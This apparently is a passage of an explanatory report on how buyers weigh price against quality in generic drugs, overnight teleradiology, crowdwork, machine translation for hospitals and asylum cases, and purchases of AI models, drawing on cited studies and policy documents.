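The study by Noh and colleagues compares places of manufacture, so it provides only indirect evidence about price. *Poisoned Pills* (Clark-Joseph, 2026) gives results from Valisure, a laboratory that tests drugs for the US military. Across 25 drugs and 359 suppliers, Valisure rated 72% of suppliers green, its best grade, and 15% red, its worst. It found no correlation between price and quality. Valisure earns its money from testing, so it benefits when people worry about bad drugs, but that gives it no obvious reason to deny a link between price and quality.

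If Valisure is right, a hospital that knew which suppliers to choose could often get better drugs without paying more. The result doesn't rule out the explanation Noh and colleagues prefer. Years of falling prices may have pushed some manufacturers to cut corners while others found harmless ways to save, and both could now charge the same price.

### Scans read overnight

Some American hospitals send emergency scans taken at night to radiologists in countries where it is daytime, who return a preliminary report. A radiologist at the hospital later reads the scan again and writes the final report.

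US rules help keep this arrangement in place. A doctor who reads scans for an American hospital generally needs a licence from the state where the patient is. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, generally doesn't pay for services performed outside the country, so hospitals have a financial reason to keep the final reading in the US.

Agrawal, Agrawal and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic survey of discrepancy rates in an international teleradiology service*, examined 126,449 cases the service handled in 2008. They compared its preliminary reports with the hospitals' final ones and confirmed 227 errors, or about one in 557 cases. Most were minor or mattered only in the long term. Hospitals don't report every disagreement, but even after adding an estimate of the missed errors, the team found clinically significant errors in fewer than 1% of cases. The researchers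 were assessing their own employer, but a large American company that also reads scans remotely has similar figures. The numbers in Applied Radiology's *Discrepancies Found Among 5.9 Million Radiological Examinations* work out to major disagreements in 0.14% of the company's preliminary readings and minor ones in 0.29%.

Many hospitals instead leave the night's scans to trainee radiologists. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* cites studies in which the final report on a CT scan differed from the trainee's in 2.0% to 15.1% of cases. Those rates are much higher than the offshore service's, but a hospital that checks every trainee's report the next day will find more disagreements than a remote service that waits for its clients to report them. The figures give no sign that the radiologists abroad were worse than trainees, but they don't prove that they were better.

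Offshore radiology is a weak test of how low prices affect quality, because the service in the study used radiologists with full American qualifications. Its main advantage was that they were awake during the American night. The second reading came too late to undo any treatment that doctors had started overnight, but it meant that a qualified person looked at the scan itself before the report became final. At Thomas Hospital, the doctor's signature should have served the same purpose, but the pre-signed form let the staff skip that check without noticing.

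## How did buyers of crowdwork deal with cheap, unreliable answers?

Some buyers of crowdwork got reliable answers from unreliable workers by putting the same question to more than one of them, since each extra answer cost only a few cents. Others paid to screen workers first. Still others accepted whatever the cheapest platform sent them, and in one comparison about three quarters of that work was unusable.

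The best-known platform is Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, which Amazon opened in 2005. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, describe how it works. A buyer splits a job into small tasks, each a form with a few questions, and sets a price for each one. Workers choose the tasks they want. The buyer sees an account number instead of a name, but can restrict a task to workers who have passed a short test or whose earlier buyers accepted most of their work. When the answers arrive, the buyer approves or rejects them and can add a bonus. A buyer can even refuse to pay and still keep the work, as Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2018) note in *Can reputation discipline the gig economy?*

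A buyer has to find bad answers before rejecting them. In *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010) point out that dishonest workers exploit the difficulty of checking results by hand. An employee may take as long to check a two-cent answer as the worker took to give it, at many times the worker's wage.

### How several bad answers make a good one

*Redundancy* means buying the same work several times and comparing the answers. Suppose the cooker firm wants to know which of 3,000 customer comments report a dangerous fault. It pays two cents an answer, and each worker is right 80% of the time. With one worker per comment, the firm gets about 600 wrong answers.

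If each worker is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a buyer who asks three workers and takes the majority answer will be right 89.6% of the time. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and exactly two are right another 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2).

| Answers per comment | Majority is right | Wrong results in 3,000 | Total price | Two more answers pay if an error costs over |
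|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 600 | $60 | $0.42 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 312 | $180 | $0.87 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 174 | $300 | $1.63 |
| 7 | 96.7% | 100 | $420 | $2.91 |

*Invented example, with answers at two cents each.*

The last column uses the same rule as for the reviewer of the translated manual. Buying three answers instead of one costs four cents more per comment and prevents 0.096 errors, so it saves money if an error costs more than 42 cents. The firm can get the same 89.6% accuracy for about $139 instead of $180 by asking two workers first and paying for a third only when they disagree.

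Unlike human review, redundancy gets cheaper as the work does. If the price of an answer halves, every threshold in the last column halves too, so a sensible buyer orders more answers and gets a more reliable result.

Majority voting requires workers who are at least fairly accurate. Ipeirotis (2011) calculates in *Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?* that reaching 95% reliability takes seven workers who are each right 80% of the time, or 67 who are each right 60% of the time. If workers are wrong more often than right on a yes-or-no question, adding votes makes the result worse.

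### Did it work with real workers?

Snow and colleagues bought 21,690 answers on MTurk for $25.82, ten for each item, and compared them with experts' answers. In one of their five tasks, workers rated how strongly a headline expressed emotions such as anger and fear. On average, the combined ratings of four workers, which cost about a tenth of a cent, agreed with the experts as well as one expert's ratings did. But the number of workers needed to match one expert varied by emotion, from two for anger to nine for surprise, and even ten were not enough for fear.

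In another task, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another. The majority answer from ten workers matched the reference answer 89.7% of the time, whereas experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of such items. Giving more weight to workers who did well on questions with known answers raised accuracy by about four percentage points. In the easiest task, workers chose the right meaning of the word "president" in 177 passages. Their majority answer differed from the experts' answer only once, and in that case the experts were wrong.

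A buyer with money left over can pay for another answer to an old question or for an answer to a new one. In *Get Another Label?* (2008), Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis studied this choice for buyers who use the answers to train software. They took 12 data sets with known answers and simulated workers who made random mistakes. On one data set, with 100 items and workers who were right 60% of the time, the software improved more from repeated answers. With 50 items from the same set and workers who were right 80% of the time, it improved more from new items. Repeated answers look even more worthwhile when new items are also expensive to obtain.

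Buyers also do better if they choose which questions to repeat. With workers who were right 60% of the time, spreading the extra answers evenly produced software that was right 73.7% of the time on average. Concentrating them on questions where both the existing answers and the software left doubt raised this to 79.5%. Repeating the questions with the most evenly split answers worked badly in the long run, because it spent most of the money on a few questions and never rechecked the ones where the first workers had all made the same mistake.

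### When workers make the same mistake

All these calculations assume that workers' errors are independent, meaning that one worker's mistake on a question doesn't make another worker more likely to get it wrong. Sheng and colleagues built this assumption into their simulation, but warn that real workers' errors are likely to be correlated and that some questions are harder than others.

Suppose every worker misreads 300 of the 3,000 comments because they are sarcastic, and workers are right about 89% of the time on the rest. Each worker is still right 80% of the time overall. But a majority of three is now right only 86.9% of the time and a majority of five 89.0%, and adding more workers can't raise accuracy above 90%. The workers also agree unanimously on the wrong answers for the sarcastic comments, so those answers look to the firm like its most reliable results.

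One person may also use several accounts. Amazon's rules forbid this, but Snow and colleagues note that the platform can guarantee only that the answers come from different accounts. If the same person supplies two of the three answers and repeats a mistake, that mistake becomes the majority answer. The firm then pays for three answers and gets 80% reliability.

### Why paying everyone more did not help

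Voting also makes poor use of good workers. If three workers are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the majority answer is right 90.2% of the time, hardly better than the best worker alone. A buyer would spend less by finding that worker and paying her more.

In 2010 Ipeirotis argued that buyers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) could not tell good workers from bad ones, making it what economists call a "market for lemons". *An Example of Ways Poorly Constructed Markets Can Fail* (Giberson, 2011) summarises the argument that buyers offer a price that reflects average work, which is too low to keep the best workers. As those workers leave, average quality falls.

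Ipeirotis's 2011 version explains why some buyers still did well. A worker who is right 99% of the time can replace 13 who are right 80% of the time. In his example, ordinary workers earn $1 an hour, so 13 of them cost $13 an hour. A buyer who has tested workers for years knows which ones are good and can pay one of them $4 an hour instead, saving about 70%. A newcomer can't copy this by offering $4 to everyone, because weaker workers will take the offer too. The newcomer would still need 13 workers to be safe, and would pay $52 an hour for them. The good workers may stay on the platform, but they work for buyers who already know them.

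The wages are invented, and the 13-to-1 ratio assumes independent errors. If workers make the same mistakes, 13 weak workers may never match the good one, which makes the good worker even more valuable. Amazon offered tested workers, called Masters, for 20% more than the usual price. Ipeirotis considered that a great bargain for buyers and thought Masters should earn two or three times the ordinary wage.

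Experiments mostly support the idea that raising everyone's pay doesn't improve accuracy. *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* cites a 2009 finding by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts that higher pay got MTurk workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. Mason and Watts thought that workers who earned more also came to think their work was worth more, and so were no more motivated. The threat of rejection may also have mattered, because workers who fear losing their pay already have a reason to do acceptable work, and a higher flat rate gives them no reason to do better.

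Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, ran randomised experiments on MTurk and found that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks. Contrary to Mason and Watts, a study by Litman and colleagues of workers in the United States and India found that higher pay produced better data. Kingsley, Gray and Suri, in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, note that economic theory predicts this, and they look for the explanation in how the market works. The evidence for paying by results is therefore stronger than the evidence for paying everyone more.

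### What a usable answer costs

Many buyers on these platforms are researchers running surveys, and redundancy can't help them much. If a psychologist asks someone how often they feel sad, nobody else's answer can correct a careless reply. The psychologist has to screen people beforehand or throw out bad responses afterwards.

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, gave the same eight-minute survey to about 500 people on each of several platforms. They counted a response as usable only if the person passed at least four of five attention checks, such as leaving a text box blank when told to. The person also had to take at least three minutes, have a location no other respondent shared, write nothing meaningless in the comment box and not describe their own answers as poor.

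| Platform | Price per response | Usable responses | Cost per usable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | $1.15 | 26% | $4.36 |
| CloudResearch | $1.24 | 62% | $2.00 |
| Prolific | $1.29 | 68% | $1.90 |
| Qualtrics | $4.35 | 53% | $8.17 |

*Price per response is the total bill divided by the number of responses.*

MTurk was the cheapest platform per response, but a usable response cost more than twice as much there as on Prolific. Qualtrics, the most expensive platform, did worse than two cheaper ones, so buyers could not judge quality by price.

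Workers on MTurk, CloudResearch and Prolific all received $0.96, so differences in pay can't explain the gap between the platforms. CloudResearch drew on MTurk's workers but let in only those it had approved, and it blocked suspicious locations and duplicate internet addresses. These filters raised the share of usable responses from 26% to 62%, for about nine cents more per response.

The requirement of a unique location, which only 53% of MTurk respondents met, may be too strict, since two honest people can live in the same place. But only 54% of MTurk respondents told the researchers that their answers were good enough to use. Even if all of those responses counted, a usable response would cost $2.11, more than on CloudResearch or Prolific under the strict definition. On a simple memory question, 52% of MTurk respondents could identify which of three short videos they had just watched,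 compared with 83% on Prolific.

Douglas and colleagues accepted only MTurk workers who had completed at least 100 surveys and had an approval rating of 95% or more, as researchers usually do. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* that these ratings are a poor guide to quality because universities generally expect researchers to pay everyone who finishes a study, however bad the answers. Researchers therefore seldom reject careless workers or automated accounts, which keep their good ratings.

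### Workers who used language models

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, described MTurk as "artificial artificial intelligence", because people did work that seemed to come from a computer. By 2023, some of those people were using language models to do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid MTurk workers $1 each to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The sample was only 46 summaries, but records of what workers typed and pasted supported the result. The classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

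*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, found nearly as much model use on Prolific, the platform with the best data in the comparison by Douglas and colleagues. The researchers estimated that about a third of 168 workers there had used a model. In a follow-up with 720 workers, the estimate was 28% when the researchers did nothing to discourage it. It fell to 16% when they asked workers not to use a model and also showed the abstract as an image or disabled copying and pasting. Of 31 workers who had almost certainly used a model, judging by signs such as impossibly fast work, only 11 admitted it.

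The summaries that the classifier attributed to a model kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others. A buyer who only wants a good summary may therefore benefit, though they could probably get the same text more cheaply directly from the model. These summaries are useless as data for a researcher studying how people summarise.

The model-written summaries were also much more alike, which is a problem for redundancy. If a third of workers copy from the same model, a buyer who asks three workers will get at least two answers from that model 26% of the time. In those cases, the majority will be wrong whenever the model is wrong. These estimates come from a writing task that suited language models unusually well, and Veselovsky and colleagues expected them to go out of date as models and habits changed.

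### Did buyers leave the cheapest platform?

Some buyers did not check the answers they bought, even in the early years. Snow and colleagues mention several studies from before 2009 that used MTurk answers without comparing them with any outside standard. One had workers paraphrase 250 phrases and then used the paraphrases as the correct answers for testing software. Early results gave buyers some reason to trust the answers. In one study that Douglas and colleagues cite, personality questionnaires had almost the same internal consistency on MTurk as in person, even when workers earned one cent.

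That trust became harder to justify. Cohen and colleagues cite several reports that poor responses on MTurk rose noticeably from mid-2018, and others that attention fell again during the pandemic. When they collected their own data in 2021, they wanted about 210 people from each of six platforms but ended up with 175 from MTurk, mainly because they had to discard so many of its responses. They also describe a recent comparison by Stagnaro and colleagues, in which Prolific and CloudResearch gave better data but less representative samples, a platform called Lucid did the reverse, and MTurk did poorly on both.

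CloudResearch, which sold access to screened MTurk workers, has since begun to phase out that service in favour of Connect, which has its own pool of workers. This doesn't show how many researchers have switched.

For buyers who stayed on MTurk and did not screen responses, bad answers could distort findings as well as add noise. Douglas and colleagues cite research in which careless responses made the link between two variables look stronger than it was, or even reversed its direction. A researcher who saved 14 cents a response by choosing MTurk over Prolific could therefore publish a false result.

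## How good does a machine translation have to be for buyers to accept it?

A firm that buys a translation often can't read it, so it has to decide how much accuracy to pay for without being able to judge the result. Buyers have readily accepted rough machine translation where the alternative was no translation. They have also used it in place of paid translators, sometimes in hospitals and asylum cases, where a wrong word can harm someone's health or lose them the right to stay in a country.

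### Four grades of translation

The translation trade calls correcting a machine's text, as the cooker firm's reviewer does, *post-editing*. Light post-editing makes the text understandable and accurate, while full post-editing makes it as good as a human translation.

| Grade | What people do | What the cooker firm might use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Raw machine translation | Nothing | Finding out what customers are saying |
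| Light post-editing | Correct the meaning and leave clumsy wording alone | Notes for its own repair staff |
| Full post-editing | Correct everything, including style | Most of the manual |
| Human translation with a second reader | One person translates and another compares the result with the original | The safety warnings |

International standards define the two most expensive grades of translation. ISO 18587, from 2017, covers full post-editing and requires post-editors to be as well qualified as translators, for instance with a translation degree or five years of full-time experience. It deals with light post-editing only in an annex. ISO 17100 covers human translation and requires a second reader.

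*Introduction to translation technology*, a guide for US federal agencies, describes machine translation as cheap, quick and accurate for simple, routine text. It warns that post-editing can raise the cost, and that accuracy is lower for less common languages because developers have less text to train their systems on. It recommends the European Commission's machine translation tool for the gist of a text or a first draft. A buyer who wants only the gist can accept many errors, as long as nobody later relies on the text for something more serious.

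### Translations that nobody would have paid for

The best measurement of what rough translation is worth comes from eBay, which introduced its own machine translation system for shoppers in Spanish-speaking Latin America in 2014. The system translated their searches and the titles of items on sale. Sellers would not have paid a translator to translate the title of an item like a used phone case.

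Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, compared US sales to these countries with US sales to other countries before and after the change, and estimated that the new system raised exports by 10.9%. The increase was larger for cheap items, items with long titles and inexperienced buyers, as one would expect if language had been the obstacle.

eBay had already been using Microsoft's translator, so the study measures the effect of a better machine translation rather than the first one. Human judges accepted about 82% of the old system's translated titles and 90% of the new one's. About one title in ten was therefore still unacceptable, but trade grew anyway. A bad title does little damage when the listing also has a photograph and a price. The study can't show what rough translation would be worth for a text that readers have to follow exactly.

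### Did machine translation replace translators?

Machine translation replaced some human translators. *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023, estimating Google Translate use in each area from Google searches. Where use rose by one percentage point more, the number of translators grew by about 0.7 percentage points less. Frey and Llanos-Paredes estimate that the country missed out on more than 28,000 translation jobs over the whole period. Job advertisements asking for foreign languages, especially Spanish, also grew more slowly where people used the tool more.

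Employers never created these jobs, so the estimate depends on how many translators there would have been without Google Translate. Areas where people often search for Google Translate may also differ in other ways that affect translators. But the result is hard to explain if machine translation only did work that nobody had paid for. The study doesn't measure quality, so output that was good enough for its purpose may have replaced some of the missing translators.

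In an early 2024 survey of members of the Society of Authors, a British trade union whose members include literary translators, 36% of the translators who responded said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey. In the United States, the median pay of employed interpreters and translators rose from $57,090 in May 2023 to $59,440 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That figure excludes the self-employed and includes interpreters, who translate speech, so it would not show a fall in freelance translators' rates.

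### How post-editing changes pay

Agencies often set post-editing rates as a discount on the per-word translation price. Félix do Carmo (2020), in *"Time is money" and the value of translation*, criticises this practice because the discount assumes a time saving that agencies seldom measure well.

Plitt and Masselot (2010) found that post-editing, or correcting machine translations, raised the number of words 12 translators finished per hour by 74% on average. The translators were working on software texts for Autodesk, a maker of design software. Läubli and colleagues (2019) tested a newer, neural system on German banking texts. Translators working into French became 60% faster, but those working into Italian became only 9% faster. Macken, Prou and Tezcan (2020) studied a large institution's translation service and also found gains on average, but not for every translator.

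Suppose an agency pays half its usual rate for post-editing. That rate is made up, but the speeds in the table come from the two experiments.

| Texts | Gain in words per hour | Hourly pay at half the usual rate | Rate that keeps hourly pay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2010 | 74% | 87% of the old pay | 57% of the usual rate |
| Banking, German to French | 60% | 80% | 63% |
| Banking, German to Italian | 9% | 55% | 92% |

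A post-editor paid half the usual rate has to work twice as fast to earn the same. None of these groups came close to doubling their speed on average, and the easiest way to make up the difference is to read less carefully. A buyer who pays one discounted rate for all languages may therefore get a much less thorough check in some of them, even though the invoice lists every text as post-edited.

### Does post-editing lower quality?

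In experiments, machine translations that a person has corrected, or "post-edited", are usually no worse than translations written from scratch, at least for technical and business texts. Autodesk's own reviewers found more sentences to correct in translations written from scratch than in post-edited ones. Läubli and colleagues also found that post-editing produced work of similar or better quality.

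A better language model can improve both the speed and the quality of translators' work. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave 300 professional translators 1,800 tasks with help from language models of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model cut the time per task by 12.3%, raised the grade of the finished work by 0.18 standard deviations and raised earnings per minute by 16.1%. Those earnings included bonuses for good work, which gave the translators more reason to maintain quality than they would have at an agency that pays a flat discounted rate.

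The results are less favourable for style. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) found that post-edited texts used simpler language than human translations and stayed closer to the wording of the original. *Creativity in translation* (Guerberof-Arenas and Toral, 2022) found that human translations of a Kurt Vonnegut story were more creative than post-edited ones. These differences matter a great deal for a novel but hardly at all for a cooker manual, where plain sentences that follow the English closely are not errors.

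The evidence gives little reason to think that correcting a machine's text in itself makes translations less reliable. But the translators in the experiments had agreed to take part and had time to do the job, so the results can't show what happens when an agency also lowers the rate and shortens the deadline.

### Did buyers know what they were getting?

Someone who pastes a foreign news article into Google Translate probably knows the result will be rough. But for a buyer who publishes a translation in a language they can't read, translation is close to what economists call a credence good, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it.

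Even people who can read a translation tend to judge it more by how smoothly it reads than by whether its meaning is right. In *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), Martindale and Carpuat showed people translations with different kinds of error and asked how much they trusted the system. Trust dropped sharply after clumsy sentences, but much less after smooth sentences with the wrong meaning. Newer systems produce much smoother sentences than older ones, so readers now have fewer clues that a translation is wrong.

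Some tools can help people judge a translation they can't read. Mehandru and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, asked 65 English-speaking doctors to decide whether to give patients machine-translated instructions in Chinese, which the doctors couldn't read. An automatic estimate of quality helped them decide which translations to rely on. Translating the text back into English was better at revealing errors that could seriously harm a patient. Both checks cost far less than a translator, but neither is human review as defined here, because a doctor who can't read Chinese can't correct the translation.

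There isn't enough evidence to estimate how many buyers overall knowingly accepted worse translations. A firm that orders light post-editing has at least chosen a lower grade of translation, but a firm that orders full post-editing at a rate too low to pay for it may believe it is getting a better translation than it receives.

### Hospital instructions

Patients leaving an emergency department usually get a sheet of instructions about medicines, symptoms to watch for and when to come back. Doctors write part of it for each patient minutes before discharge, so a hospital can't translate the whole sheet in advance.

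Khoong and colleagues (2019) ran 100 such sheets, with 647 sentences, through Google Translate. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Fifteen of the Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 of the Chinese ones (8%) had errors that could have caused significant harm. If each of these sentences was on a different sheet, 15 of 100 Spanish-speaking patients and 50 of 100 Chinese-speaking patients would have received a potentially harmful error.

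Taira and colleagues (2021) had native speakers judge machine translations of 20 common emergency-department phrases in several languages. They found that 82.5% of the translations kept the meaning, but the share ranged from 94% in Spanish to 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. In one Armenian translation, a sentence about taking ibuprofen for pain became one about taking an anti-tank missile. A patient could notice an error that absurd, but a wrong number of tablets would look normal.

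Both studies tested systems that Google has long since replaced. Tests of language models on the same kind of text have given better results in some languages. Brewster and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT, Google Translate and professional translators on 20 sets of instructions for children leaving hospital. In Spanish and Portuguese, ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as the professionals. In Haitian Creole, raters saw a potential for clinical harm in 33.3% of ChatGPT's translations, 23.3% of Google's and 8.3% of the professionals'. Ray and colleagues (2025) tested a later model, GPT-4o, on patient instructions in Spanish and also found it comparable to professional translation.

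Even the professionals had an error rate of 8.3%, so a hospital can't buy perfect translations at any grade. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only 20 texts, and today's models are stronger than either of those tested. But a hospital that tests a model in Spanish and then uses it in Haitian Creole still has no evidence about the error rate for its Haitian patients.

The older figures also show why the same review can be worth much more in one language than in another. Suppose a translator charges $20 to check a sheet and catches 80% of the dangerous sentences (both numbers are invented). Checking 100 sheets would cost $2,000. At the rates Khoong and colleagues found, the translator would catch 40 dangerous sentences in Chinese, at $50 each, but only 12 in Spanish, at $167 each. If a dangerous sentence caused $100 of harm on average, review would be worth paying for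 in Chinese but not in Spanish.

### Police searches and asylum claims

In 2017 a Kansas highway patrol officer used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. The app's translation meant something closer to "Can I find the car?" The officer found drugs, but the authorities lost that evidence because they had relied on a free translation. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal judge excluded the drugs because the government had not shown that the driver understood what he was agreeing to.

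In asylum cases, the applicant usually suffers the consequences of translation errors. Andrew Deck (2023), in *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims*, an article for the news site Rest of World, describes a Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan. She said in her interviews that she had experienced a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. A US court rejected her claim because the accounts didn't match. Uma Mirkhail, a translator who later reviewed the documents, found that an automatic tool had changed "I" to "we".

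The English sentence read well, so only someone comparing it with the Pashto could have caught that mistake. The same error might not matter in another text, such as a letter to a friend.

ProPublica reported in 2019 that an internal manual also told US immigration officers to use free online translation services when they read refugees' social media posts. None of these cases shows how often translation errors change a decision. Applicants who lose because of an error may never find out, so even a full count of known cases would be a poor guide to the total.

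### Two opposite policies in the United States

Since 2024, one US policy has required hospitals to pay for human review of important texts translated by machine, and another has encouraged federal agencies to save money by using machine translation.

The first comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law. The section bans discrimination, including against people who speak little English, in health programmes that receive federal money. It covers nearly the whole health system, including hospitals, clinics, insurers, nursing homes and state agencies (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025, *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*).

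Under a rule the health department issued in May 2024, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

- The text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Instructions on how much insulin to take would meet at least one of these tests. A notice about parking might meet none.

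The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to health organisations, adds that employees do not count as qualified just because they say they speak the language well. In an emergency, staff may use an unchecked machine translation while they look for an interpreter, but a translator must check it as soon as practicable. For texts that don't need review, the organisation should warn patients that the translation may contain errors.

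This sorting roughly matches the one implied by the break-even loss. The emergency exception covers cases where the only alternative to a rough translation is no translation. But the rule uses fixed categories instead of measured error rates, so it requires the same review for Spanish, which a machine nearly always translates correctly, as for Armenian, which it often gets wrong.

When the department proposed the rule in 2022, *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, an article in the trade publication Slator, described it as compulsory post-editing. The final wording requires less than full post-editing, since the translator has to make sure the text is accurate but doesn't have to make it read like a human translation. It also sets no minimum time for the review, so a hospital could technically comply with a hurried check that misses many errors.

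The review requirement still stands, although a federal court in Mississippi cancelled other parts of the rule in October 2025. Those parts extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register lists the cancelled provisions, which do not include the section on language assistance. According to the notice, the rest of the rule remains in force. In July 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contained the requirement.

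Enforcement may weaken. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule under Title VI, an older civil rights law that also protects people who speak little English. Under the rule, the health department will no longer find discrimination merely because a policy harms one group more than another. A hospital that stops checking its translations seldom intends to harm anyone, so complaints about bad translations could become harder to win under Title VI. The rule does not repeal the review requirement in Section 1557.

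The second policy is the Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), a memo the Attorney General sent to all federal agencies in July 2025. President Trump's order had made English the official language of the United States. Under the heading "Use Technology to Save Costs", the memo encourages agencies to consider "responsible use" of AI and machine translation. Agencies should translate mission-critical information accurately and add a note that the English version is authoritative. The memo does not mention having a person check the translation.

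The federal guide to translation technology had told agencies that a competent human translator should check every translation. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* contrasts that advice with the Justice Department's new position, and reports that the department declined to comment when asked how agencies should limit the risk. One former official told Nextgov that a person who misunderstands a form may miss a benefit they are owed. The agency that saved the translator's fee would not bear that loss, and might even spend less because the benefit went unpaid.

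Besides saving money, the memo is meant to reduce non-essential services in other languages and promote assimilation, according to the Department of Justice's press release, *Justice Department Releases Guidance on Implementing President Trump's Executive Order*. The memo asks agencies to consider which programmes they could run in English only. An unchecked machine translation may be an improvement for an agency that would otherwise publish nothing in Spanish. Michael Boyce, who formerly led a team of AI specialists at the Department of Homeland Security, told Nextgov that leaving material untranslated also carries risks, though he wanted agencies to test the tools with users. If an agency used to pay translators, following the memo's advice could mean more errors. Nextgov cites reports that the administration had already cancelled at least ten contracts for language services, but does not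 report what replaced them.

The review requirement still applies to hospitals despite the memo. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* explains that the memo applies only to federal agencies and doesn't change the duties of organisations that receive federal money. Some federal health programmes, such as Medicare and the Indian Health Service, fall under both policies. Because the memo tells agencies to comply with existing law, these programmes still need a qualified translator for critical texts, however cheap machine translation is.

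Advice for other agencies is still incomplete. In July 2025, the Justice Department suspended LEP.gov, the government's website on serving people who speak little English, and promised new guidance. *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language* (Williams, 2026) reports that the department has since published another memo, with comments due by 11 January.

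## Have buyers of generative AI chosen cheaper work or better work?

Businesses that buy AI have chosen both cheaper and better work. In 2025 they mostly used falling prices to move to better models, and kept paying about the same per token. In 2026 the average price they paid fell sharply because cheap models accounted for much of the growth in use, though expensive models still brought in most of the revenue. Firms that used AI to replace their own staff have had more mixed results, and a few have publicly changed their approach.

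### Better models for the same money

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that low prices need not lead to worse work. They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, and checked many of their findings against records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They rated the models on an index that combines eight benchmarks.

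The price of matching GPT-4, the best model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years, so a buyer happy with GPT-4's accuracy could have cut its bill by 99.9%. But the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed roughly level through 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. The median score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 that year. The 2026 version of the paper quoted at length in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* concludes that firms are upgrading to more capable models as prices fall.

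Many of these upgrades cost nothing extra. Anthropic sold Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and use of the old model fell by about as much as use of the new one rose. Total use grew as developers adopted Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but well short of the best models. No rival visibly lost customers, so developers were probably using it for work they had not bought before. Demirer and colleagues had no comparison group for these launches, so something else that happened in the same weeks could explain the changes.

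A model with a higher score should make fewer mistakes on the same task. But developers may have given the better models harder tasks. If so, the finished work may not have become more reliable.

Buyers on OpenRouter also used closed models for most of their tokens, even though open models with the same benchmark score cost about 90% less. Open models are cheaper because their developers publish them for any company to run, and those companies compete on price. The paper's introduction puts open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens at under 30% throughout, but its own data show the share rising from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and falling back to 25% by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or that buyers worry about privacy, support and unfamiliar brands.

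### Most buyers don't use the best model

Few buyers paid for the best performance available. In December 2025 the top model scored above 0.7, but 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. On average, programmers used the most capable models, with a score of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for trivia questions and 0.32 for translation. People who used AI for role-play also chose much weaker models than programmers did.

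OpenRouter's customers are mostly young technology companies, and they use nearly half of the tokens they buy for programming. The Azure customers are more established firms, and most of their use was also of models well below the top.

More recent figures from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, suggest a limit to what firms will pay. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that Claude Fable 5, then widely considered the best model on sale, made up only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, argues that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. But Fable 5 had only just returned after a suspension of almost three weeks, and it quickly reached 13% of all spending on the platform run by Vercel, a web hosting company.

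Choosing a weaker model can be sensible. If a model with a score of 0.32 already translates a product listing well enough, a better one saves the buyer very little. The scores measure performance in subjects such as mathematics and coding, so they may be a poor guide to how well a model translates.

### What changed in 2026

According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), paid token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, while spending grew 7.6-fold. The average price per token therefore fell by 83%.

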